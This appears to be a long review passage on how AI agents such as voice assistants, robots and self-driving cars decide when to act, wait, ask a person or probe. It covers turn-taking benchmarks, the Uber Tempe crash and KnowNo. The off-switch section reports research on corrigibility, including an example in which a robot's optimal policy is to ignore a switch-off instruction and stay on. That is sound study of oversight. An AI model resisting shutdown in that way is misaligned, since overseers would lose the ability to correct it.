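The proof requires missing the deadline to be at least half as bad as a wrong choice. Otherwise the agent may prefer to let time run out, and the bounds can move apart as the deadline approaches. This applies to the car at the kerb, so it should not lower its standard for driving on just because time is short. The voice assistant with a payment in progress meets the proof's condition, because letting time run out may be the mistake it was trying to avoid.

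A deadline alone is not a reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that if an agent has a hard deadline and gains nothing else from speed, the best test for normally distributed data never decides before the deadline. The reasons to decide sooner are that waiting would make the outcome worse, or that the evidence is already so one-sided that more of it could not change the choice.

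Designers also have to subtract the time the action takes from the time available for waiting. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to react and brake, and a hand will arrive in 0.6 seconds, only 0.3 seconds remain for gathering evidence, which is enough for one glance instead of three.

### When has the speaker finished?

Voice assistants provide the most evidence about waiting because they must either respond or wait every time a person falls silent. The person may have finished or may only be pausing to think.

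People take turns in conversation very quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found that speakers of all of them avoided talking over each other and kept silences short. The average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

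In conversation, people predict when a speaker will finish instead of waiting for silence. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) recorded and labelled 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors. When interruptions are left out, the next speaker typically started 151 milliseconds before the other had finished.

The simplest voice systems use a timer and reply after a fixed length of silence, but silence is a poor sign that someone has finished speaking. In Jiang and colleagues' recordings, the median pause within one person's turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between speakers, when there was one, was 0.38 seconds. Any timer short enough to feel natural will therefore cut people off. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a study of Turkish speech, calculated that a timer would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn to interrupt no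 more than 10% of pauses.

Learned detectors also use the words or the sound of the voice. For example, "I'd like a table for" is unfinished, however long the silence after it. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* (2026) gave its finished and unfinished examples the same 150 milliseconds of trailing silence, so that a detector had to rely on the speech before it. The detector in *Less can be More* (2026) marks a turn as over only when its score has stayed above a threshold for eight readings in a row, or 320 milliseconds. The robot similarly waits for several glances that agree.

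The Turkish study tested a rule with a built-in deadline. After a short silence, the agent checks whether the words so far seem complete. If they do, it replies. Otherwise, it waits until a longer time limit runs out. With the best text-based detector, this rule saved only about a tenth of a second compared with the plain timer when both interrupted 10% of pauses.

Other detectors do better. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems in 2026, counting a turn end as detected if the system responded within three seconds. These are some of the results:

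| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| SmartTurn v3 | 75.2% | 4.7% | 1,017 ms |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |

The two OpenAI modes differ only in how they detect the end of a turn. One interrupts more than half of all pauses, and the other misses most real endings. VAP, a research model, has the best balance. It continuously predicts which of the two people will be speaking soon, which is closer to what human listeners do. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Gemini's delay includes the time to produce a reply and send it over the network, and because the researchers trained some research models on similar conversations but tested commercial tools as sold.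 Even so, no system that kept false alarms low came near human timing.

*Voice-Light* (2026) set a target for detectors to interrupt at most 5% of pauses, catch at least 70% of turn ends, and take no more than 800 milliseconds in 95% of cases. None of the detectors it compared met all three conditions.

### Telling "uh-huh" from an interruption

While an agent is talking, a sound from the other person may be an interruption, and the agent should then stop. It may also be a backchannel, such as "uh-huh" or "ok", which means the person is listening and wants the agent to go on.

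Mistaking a backchannel for agreement can be expensive. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that negotiate freight rates with hauliers, using recordings of one speaker as the haulier. Two of the agents used open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit, which link separate programs for recognising speech, choosing a reply and speaking it. With default settings, both stopped at almost every backchannel. An "ok" spoken over the agent also led it to register a deal in 3 of 15 calls with Pipecat and 2 of 15 with LiveKit. This never happened with GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks without separate stages. The counts are small, but registering a deal because of an "ok" is a clear example of a false start. An agent could stop speaking at the first "ok", since it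 loses little by doing so, but require much stronger evidence before it records a contract.

An interruption and a backchannel begin alike, so no detector can reliably tell them apart immediately. In Jiang and colleagues' test, systems that decided within about 200 milliseconds were poor at distinguishing them. OpenAI's silence-only mode caught 99% of interruptions but also reacted to 46% of backchannels and stray noises, while SmartTurn caught only 11% of interruptions. VAP took about a second, caught 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to 10.7% of backchannels and stray noises. Kyutai's detector was a good compromise, taking 559 milliseconds to catch 89.8% of interruptions with 8.1% false alarms.

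In the same recordings, speakers who were interrupted and gave way kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds first. A voice agent can therefore listen for a second before it gives way without being ruder than a human. The wait is harder to justify when the caller is trying to stop a payment, so the agent should then pause on weaker evidence.

The right setting also depends on the conversation. Every system that Jiang and colleagues tested for detecting interruptions gave more false alarms in casual chat than in arguments, because people use more backchannels when chatting. So a bound that suits a complaints line may be too low for a companion app.

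### From timers to full-duplex models

Older voice systems wait until a detector registers that the person has finished speaking, then transcribe the speech, compose a reply and read it out. Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time, so they can keep revising their response as new sound arrives. Moshi, a 2024 model, learned to do this from 7 million hours of audio.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM Is All You Need*, adapted an existing language model for full-duplex conversation with about 30 hours of computing on one processor. Every 80 milliseconds, their system decides whether to stay silent or start speaking, or, if it is already speaking, whether to continue, pause or yield. Wald's test involves the same kind of repeated choice, but it uses an explicit bound, whereas this system learned when to act through training. They found it less likely than other open-source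 full-duplex models to start talking when a user merely paused.

Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests from 2025, has become a common standard. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), version 1.0 contains 727 clips of pauses, finished turns, backchannels and interruptions. Version 1.5 has 498 examples of sounds that overlap with the agent's speech, including background voices and remarks to somebody else.

Models that listen continuously can still mistime their responses. *D2* (2026) reports that the full-duplex model BayLing-Duplex responded to every interruption in the test and answered after 86% of finished turns, but it took an average of 5.6 seconds to answer and interrupted 28% of artificial pauses. In Jiang and colleagues' longer conversations, Moshi gradually fell silent and caught only 23% of turn ends. Published delays can also be misleadingly short. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics*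 (2026) points out that Full-Duplex-Bench records a delay of zero when a system starts speaking before the turn has ended, even if it only said "mm-hm".

Researchers disagree in practice about whether interrupting or replying late deserves more weight. *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training* counts a detection more than 50 milliseconds early as a false alarm but sets no limit on lateness, on the grounds that interrupting is worse than a modest delay. Late replies matter far more in *EVA-Bench* (2026), which scores whole voice agents. Few replies in its tests came within 200 milliseconds of the end of a turn, while replies that took 2.75 seconds or more did much to distinguish good agents from bad ones.

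An agent may be able to reply sooner without listening for less time. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the delay that a caller would hear with three systems and found medians of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. GPT-Live was the fastest, and by its own timestamps it started to answer 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped. Most of the remaining delay, about 1.4 seconds, was the time the audio took to travel to OpenAI's service and back. Using an outside tool added about another second in all three systems. Designers can shorten those steps and keep the listening time that prevents false starts. An agent can also prepare a reply while it listens, and discard it if the person keeps talking.

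### The Uber crash in Tempe

Waiting is much more dangerous when the agent is moving. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The woman made no gesture to the car, and the system did not misread a request. It was unsure what type of road user she was and what path she would take. The crash is relevant because of how the system handled that uncertainty as time ran out. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash:

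| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
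| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | | Car hits her at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been. In Wald's terms, this reset the running total to zero. Several seconds of observations showed something moving steadily across the road, and the car needed to brake whether it was a cyclist or a pedestrian. But the system could not combine those observations, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car travelled about 85 metres at a nearly constant speed of around 44 mph between first detecting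 her and recognising the emergency.

Uber's self-driving system then deliberately waited another second, which Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required unusually hard or abrupt braking, the system held off for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the design allowed maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

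When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. This ignores the time the brakes need to build up force. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

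The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the suppression, as the probable cause of the crash. She failed to monitor them because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also concluded that designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier.

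Uber later removed action suppression and changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, newer software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

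## Asking the person

Watching people helps only if they do something informative before the deadline, whereas a question can get the missing fact directly. The caller who said "wait, no" may never explain the remark unprompted, but if the assistant asks whether to cancel the order, the caller can answer in one word.

The main reason to ask is that the person usually knows the answer. They may also want something the agent has not considered, and an agent that only watches will never choose an option that is missing from its list.

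Asking one question can prevent a mistake that does far more harm than the interruption. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. It takes a few seconds to ask which bowl the person means, and microwaving the metal one could start a fire.

Asking also leaves the decision with the person. If the assistant cancels the order on a guess, the caller may object even if the guess was right, because it was their money and their choice.

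### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the case for deferring to a person. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait. If the robot proposes the action, the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be.

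Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask a person who errs one time in five | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 |

A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so a robot that asks first gets the possible gain without the possible loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare the person's reply to free information, which cannot hurt an ideal agent.

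The proof holds only if the person's choice depends on how good the action is. The robot would gain nothing by letting a random event, such as a lightning strike, switch it off.

People who make mistakes can still be worth asking. In the example, asking beats doing nothing as long as the person errs less than three times in seven. But a robot that is confident the action is good may do better to act without asking. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7, while asking the person who errs one time in five is worth only 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

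Designers cannot solve this by making an agent doubt everything. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot that was less certain than its evidence warranted deferred to the person more readily but achieved less for them. The loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

The game supports leaving the decision with the person only while the robot is uncertain. The robot defers only because the person knows something it doesn't, so it gains nothing by asking once it is certain. If the caller has a right to decide what happens to the order, the agent needs a separate rule to protect that right, such as the permission check in Tang and colleagues' scheme.

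### Delay, repetition and unshared knowledge

So far we have assumed that asking takes no time. Suppose instead that the benefit of a good action starts at 10 and falls by 1 for every second the robot waits for a reply. With the person who errs one time in five, asking is worth 3.2 minus 0.48 for each second of waiting. If the reply takes longer than about 6.7 seconds, the robot would do better to abandon the action without asking.

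Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that the original result assumes a rational person, a single round and feedback that is no burden to give. They imagine a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a couch cushion. It would never do anything unwanted, but would need so much attention that it would be useless. If asking does burden the person, the best robot sometimes acts without asking.

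When the game lasts several rounds, the limited choice of replies causes a problem. In one of Freedman and Gleave's examples, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one harmful and one useful. It proposes the harmful one, and the person can only refuse by telling it to switch off. The robot's best policy is then to ignore the instruction, stay on and propose the useful action. Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", so that "off" can mean "switch off" again. Ordinary questions need the same care, because a bare "no" to "Shall I cancel the order?" could mean "keep it" or "not yet, I'm thinking".

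A question can also fail to use what the agent knows. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running the code has these payoffs, with all four cases equally likely, and not running it is worth 0:

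| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user should say yes only if they are on version 2.0, and this policy is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about code for version 2.0. This raises the average to 1.75.

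But the assistant could ask a better question. If it says "This code is for version 1.0. Shall I run it?", the user can approve exactly the right cases, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to a rational person without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed and feedback is free. When time is short, the agent may be able to pass on only some of its observations.

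### KnowNo

In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a system that gives robots a statistical rule for when to ask. The robots use a language model to plan.

1. The language model suggests up to four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring single letters avoids a bias against plans that take more words to describe.
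3. The system keeps every option whose score is above a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks the person to choose among them.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers with a known error rate. The researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. For a target of 85%, the basic method uses the highest threshold that the right option's score met or exceeded in at least 341 of the 400 situations.

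Suppose the cutoff score is 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both stay in the set and the robot asks. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl stays, and the robot puts it in the microwave.

This works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of old ones. So the right option is in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate the user accepts. Ren and colleagues made the threshold slightly stricter, to be 99% sure the guarantee would hold for the particular examples they collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored each example by its weakest step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

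KnowNo can meet its target even when its language model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the question, KnowNo still met the target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

The guarantee does rest on other assumptions:

- New situations must come from the same distribution as the examples. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a family home.
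- The person must answer correctly.
- The text given to the model must describe the scene accurately.
- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen step.

The target success rate is also an average, so a robot with an 85% target could succeed on nearly every clear instruction and fail on most ambiguous ones. All failures count equally, whether the robot brings the wrong drink or microwaves the metal bowl.

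Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots against a simpler rule, which adds options in order of score until the scores sum to a chosen total. They tuned the simpler rule to make plans as good as KnowNo's in simulation.

| Task | Method | Tasks completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food | Simpler rule | 72% | 72% of steps |
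| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 38% | None |
| Kitchen errands | KnowNo | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen errands | Simpler rule | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen errands | Never asks | 51% | None |

Asking was clearly helpful, and KnowNo needed fewer questions to reach the same success rate. It still needed help at least once in 92% of sorting trials, although these were deliberately full of ambiguity. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out the plan.

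### What later systems changed

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with robots that understand a request but can't carry it out. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts where each will lead and describes the results in words. A model then picks the descriptions that fit the request, or "none of the above". If several different outcomes fit, the robot asks which one the user wants. If only "none of the above" is left, asking what the user wants wouldn't help, so the robot asks a human to take over the controls and learns from the demonstration.

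The system also lists what the user might mean before it scores the options. If the user tells it to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the list includes the possibility that the user may be left-handed, even if all ten sampled movements lead to the right-hand hole. In tests with ambiguous instructions, the system's success rate with clarification was 15 percentage points higher than that of a similar system that did not check its confidence.

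*LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) uses conformal prediction to label a surgeon's whole request as ambiguous or not. The system can ask for clarification when it classifies a request as ambiguous or cannot classify it. The calibration set had only 40 requests, which is very few for a system meant for surgery.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) replaced KnowNo's target success rate with explicit penalties, similar to those Horvitz used for office software. The penalty is 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 20 for executing an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the robot should act when it is at least 83% sure that the instruction is clear. The threshold rises to 95% if the doubt is whether the instruction is unsafe. Doubling the penalty for questions lowers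 the 83% threshold to 71%, so a designer can adjust the robot for a hurried user without retraining it.

Derner calibrated the system on household instructions, including some from *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks. On new household instructions, its decisions had an average penalty of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the same language models without the system. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Its advantage was less consistent in two unfamiliar settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, where its penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. Each decision requires eleven outputs from a language model, which could be too slow near a deadline, although a lighter version needs only two.

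### When people ask

*Act or Clarify* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) studied when humans choose to ask. In one experiment, 125 people read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, name only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied whether the menu had four drinks or eight and whether the customer's likely preference was clear.

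With a long menu, participants asked more often when the preference was unclear. With a short menu, an unclear preference made no reliable difference to how often they asked, and they listed everything instead. So uncertainty led to questions mainly when listing everything, the safe answer, took some effort.

In the other experiment, 120 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond to an order in various ways. For example, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty raised it no further. The rating for acting directly fell by 26 points with a little uncertainty and by another 8 with more. The possible mistakes were either trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.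 Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only 4.5 points. Decision theory would suggest a larger increase for a mistake as serious as breaking down the wrong door, but nobody in the experiment faced real consequences.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the bartender results with expected regret, which is another name for the value of information when the answer would be perfect. In their model, naming the right kind of drink is worth 1 and naming the wrong kind is worth 0. Listing everything is worth 1 minus the effort, which they estimated from the data as 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. The chance of asking is

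1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3.6 × (regret − 0.18)))

The average estimates give these predictions:

| Menu | Preference | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 | 62% |
| Long | Fairly clear | Name the likelier kind | 0.17 | 49% |
| Short | Unclear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short | Fairly clear | List everything | 0.11 | 44% |

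The model matched how often people asked, and it predicted the data better than versions that ignored either effort or uncertainty. It was worse at predicting which answer people gave when they didn't ask, because they tended to pick whichever kind of drink was mentioned last in the scene. The curve is also more gradual than an ideal agent's threshold, since people sometimes ask when the regret is small and sometimes act when it is large.

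### Questions that are quick to answer

A good question should use only the words needed to tell the possible intentions apart, and it should depend on something the person can recall at once. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, October 2026) combined both requirements for robots that fetch objects.

Their system calculates how much asking about each visual feature would reduce uncertainty. If four equally likely drinks are all different colours, asking about colour identifies the right drink. If two are large and two are small, asking about size only halves the list. When two features are equally informative, the system picks the one that people find easier to remember. The researchers had asked 1,200 people to look at an object, close the picture and rank its features. Printed text and colour generally ranked near the top, and material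 and size near the bottom.

The researchers then compared questions in 120 scenes. Their system asked, for instance, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" Answers to its questions identified the right object 88.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the same language model wrote questions freely and 73.7% when the model chose a single feature by itself. Participants also ranked the system's questions as the easiest to answer. The test favoured short questions somewhat, because the researchers chose scenes in which one well-chosen feature was enough. Participants had the picture in front of them, unlike someone calling to a robot from another room.

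If one reading is much more likely than the others, a yes-or-no question is usually faster than a list. The robot in Aliasghari and Nejat's *PARAssist* (2026) can offer its best guess with a short reason, such as having seen the user in the laundry room two minutes earlier. If the guess is 70% likely to be right, one "yes" will settle the matter 70% of the time. If three options are equally likely, that would happen only a third of the time, so the robot should name all three.

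When an agent needs more than a choice between objects, it should say what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot learn tasks from demonstrations, such as carrying a coffee cup past a laptop. If the demonstrations didn't show how much the distance to the laptop mattered, the robot said it was unsure about that distance and asked for another demonstration. People gave more useful demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after watching the robot move. Merker and colleagues limit the robot's questions to features that are likely to matter, because asking about too many overloads people.

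A question's length matters more as the deadline gets closer. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the question about the three books takes 4.4 seconds to say, while "Red, orange or white?" takes 1.6. The person then has to reply, and the system has to process the reply. Even the shortest spoken question would take too long for the worker whose hand will reach the robot arm in 0.6 seconds.

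An agent can sometimes remove the time pressure before it asks. Once the voice assistant has put the payment on hold, the caller can take ten seconds to answer. Combining a safe default with a question is often better than either alone, if the default preserves the person's options.

### The missing time pressure

None of these experiments measured how asking performs against a deadline. Ren and colleagues assumed people would answer correctly and did not penalize response time. Yuan and colleagues counted a question as a single time step of human effort. Derner used scripted replies and gave a question the same penalty however long the answer took. Terashima and colleagues measured ease by ranking, so they don't know how many seconds their questions saved. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest varying time pressure in future experiments.

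The studies are therefore good evidence that clarification improves an agent's choices, but they don't show when the improvement justifies the delay. KnowNo's kitchen results do allow a rough estimate. Asking in 67% of tasks raised the share completed from 51% to 76%, which is one extra success for every 2.7 questions. On average, then, a question was worth asking if the harm from the delay and interruption was less than about 37% of the value of a completed task. That is easily true for a robot clearing a counter after lunch, but it may not be for one fetching a fire extinguisher. Wrong or late answers would lower the limit.

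## Making a small test move

When a pedestrian at the kerb waves at a driverless car, the car has no good way to ask what the wave meant. The pedestrian may not hear a loudspeaker over the traffic and has no easy way to reply. But if the car creeps forward half a metre, the pedestrian will probably step back or step out, and either reaction is better evidence of what they intend than the wave.

Test actions like this are most useful when speech is impossible or too slow. They need no shared language, and people can react to a moving car faster than they can answer a question.

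A test action can also produce evidence that watching never would. Two cautious drivers who reach a junction together may each wait for the other, and neither learns anything while both stand still. Human drivers usually solve this by edging forward.

The test move can also make progress. The car is already rolling if the pedestrian steps back, and it loses almost nothing by stopping if the pedestrian steps out. This is less risky than committing fully to the most likely reading and relying on correction afterwards.

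### How much one reaction is worth

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a junction without traffic lights as another car approaches. Its initial estimate is a 50% chance that the other driver is attentive and a 50% chance that they are distracted. Attentive drivers yield to a car inching forward 90% of the time, and distracted drivers 20% of the time. If the car inches forward and the other driver yields, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82%. If the other driver keeps coming, it falls to 11%.

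Now suppose the car only watches for a small cue, such as a slight change of speed, that 55% of attentive drivers and 45% of distracted drivers show. Seeing the cue raises the car's belief that the driver is attentive from 50% to just 55%. The car would need eight independent cues, all pointing the same way, to be as sure as it is after one yield.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. With two possibilities, it is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the agent is certain. In this example, inching forward removes 0.40 bits of uncertainty, averaged over both possible reactions, while looking for the cue removes 0.007.

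Being 82% confident that the other driver is attentive would not by itself justify crossing. But if the other car has stopped in response, the driver's attentiveness matters much less, because the stop makes crossing safer as well as providing evidence about the driver.

### How a car can plan its own test actions

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, developed a method for choosing such moves automatically.

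1. The car keeps a belief about something hidden in the other driver, in this case whether they are attentive or distracted.
2. It has a model of each type of driver. The researchers used demonstrations in a driving simulator to learn a reward function, which scores behaviour such as keeping to the lane, making progress and avoiding other cars. To represent a distracted driver, they reduced the weight on avoiding collisions.
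3. For each plan it considers, the car predicts how each type would respond over the next few moments, assuming that the driver picks the response with the highest score.
4. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what its belief would be after each response.
5. It picks the plan with the highest expected reward, starts to carry it out, observes the driver and plans again.

The reward for each step is

*H*(belief before) − *H*(belief after) + λ × (reward for the car's own goal)

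*H* is entropy, so the first two terms give the fall in uncertainty. The last term keeps the car pursuing its goal and avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight. Without this term, the car would make whichever move drew the most revealing reaction, even if the move was dangerous. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment.

Nobody programmed the resulting moves by hand. On a highway, the car nudged towards the other driver's lane or braked in front of them. At a junction, it inched forward.

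The researchers then tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26, who drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs the participants paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The car's estimates were more accurate when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers. Averaged over both methods, the estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

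The study shows that real people's reactions can separate the two groups roughly as the model predicts. The study was small, though, and nobody in it could get hurt. The very strong statistical results probably reflect many measurements of the same eight people.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues extended the method to drivers' intentions and found that probing also made the car more efficient. At a junction, their car sometimes reversed to get the other driver to go first.

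### When watching is enough

An agent doesn't need a test action if it can learn the answer from people's ordinary behaviour. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometre. They compared a planner that could make otherwise unfavourable moves to gain information with a simpler one that learned only by watching.

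The more complex planner had a significant advantage when drivers' traits were unrelated, for example when a driver's speed gave no clue to how willing they were to make room. When the traits were perfectly correlated, the two planners did about equally well, and nearly as well as a planner that knew every driver's style from the start. Designers should therefore check whether something easy to observe predicts what a probe would reveal before building a system that probes people.

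Crowds also reduce the need to probe, because people in them are always reacting to one another. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, simulated a robot that estimated people's personalities from how they walked. In a ring-shaped space, probing halved the robot's error when there was one person, but reduced it by only 13% when there were 100.

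Watching works badly when the agent's own behaviour hides the evidence. Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wanted to do 56 mph but was following a driverless car at 45 mph. After 50 seconds of watching, the driverless car's best estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 44 mph, because it was holding the driver back. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated 53 mph. But 50 seconds is far too long for most of the decisions considered here, and probing is fast only if a single reaction clearly distinguishes the possibilities.

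### Adding a limit on risk

In Sadigh and colleagues' formula, safety is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in information could outweigh it. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) added a fixed limit. For each way the other driver might behave, its planner simulates 100 possible futures and averages the penalties of the worst five. It rules out any move whose average is too high.

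They compared four planners in 500 simulated runs each of a lane merge and a junction without signals:

| Planner | Safe merges | Time to merge | Safe crossings | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with a risk limit | 96% | 2.0 s | 94% | 4.1 s |
| Probing with predictions of several possible paths | 92% | 5.3 s | 88% | 6.8 s |
| Risk limit without probing | 87% | 4.7 s | 84% | 5.8 s |
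| Wang and colleagues' probing method | 82% | 6.8 s | 78% | 8.0 s |

Wang and colleagues' method, which has no such limit, did worse than the planner that never probed. So probing does not improve driving by itself, and a badly designed probe can waste time and add risk.

The simulated drivers always reacted predictably to probes. Real drivers won't always do so, so these success rates are probably too high. Even with predictable drivers, the best planner had trouble in dense traffic at very high speeds, where it had little room for a useful probe. It sometimes misjudged aggressive drivers and crashed.

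### Moves that help under every reading

A robot can make a test action less wasteful by choosing one that is useful whatever the person wants. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot that helps cook one of 30 recipes without knowing which. The robot prefers actions that fit many recipes and tries to create situations in which different recipes would require different next steps from the person.

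For example, if the person may be making oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which both need. The person then has to fetch either salt for the oatmeal or sugar for the parfait, and the robot can tell from this choice which dish the person is making.

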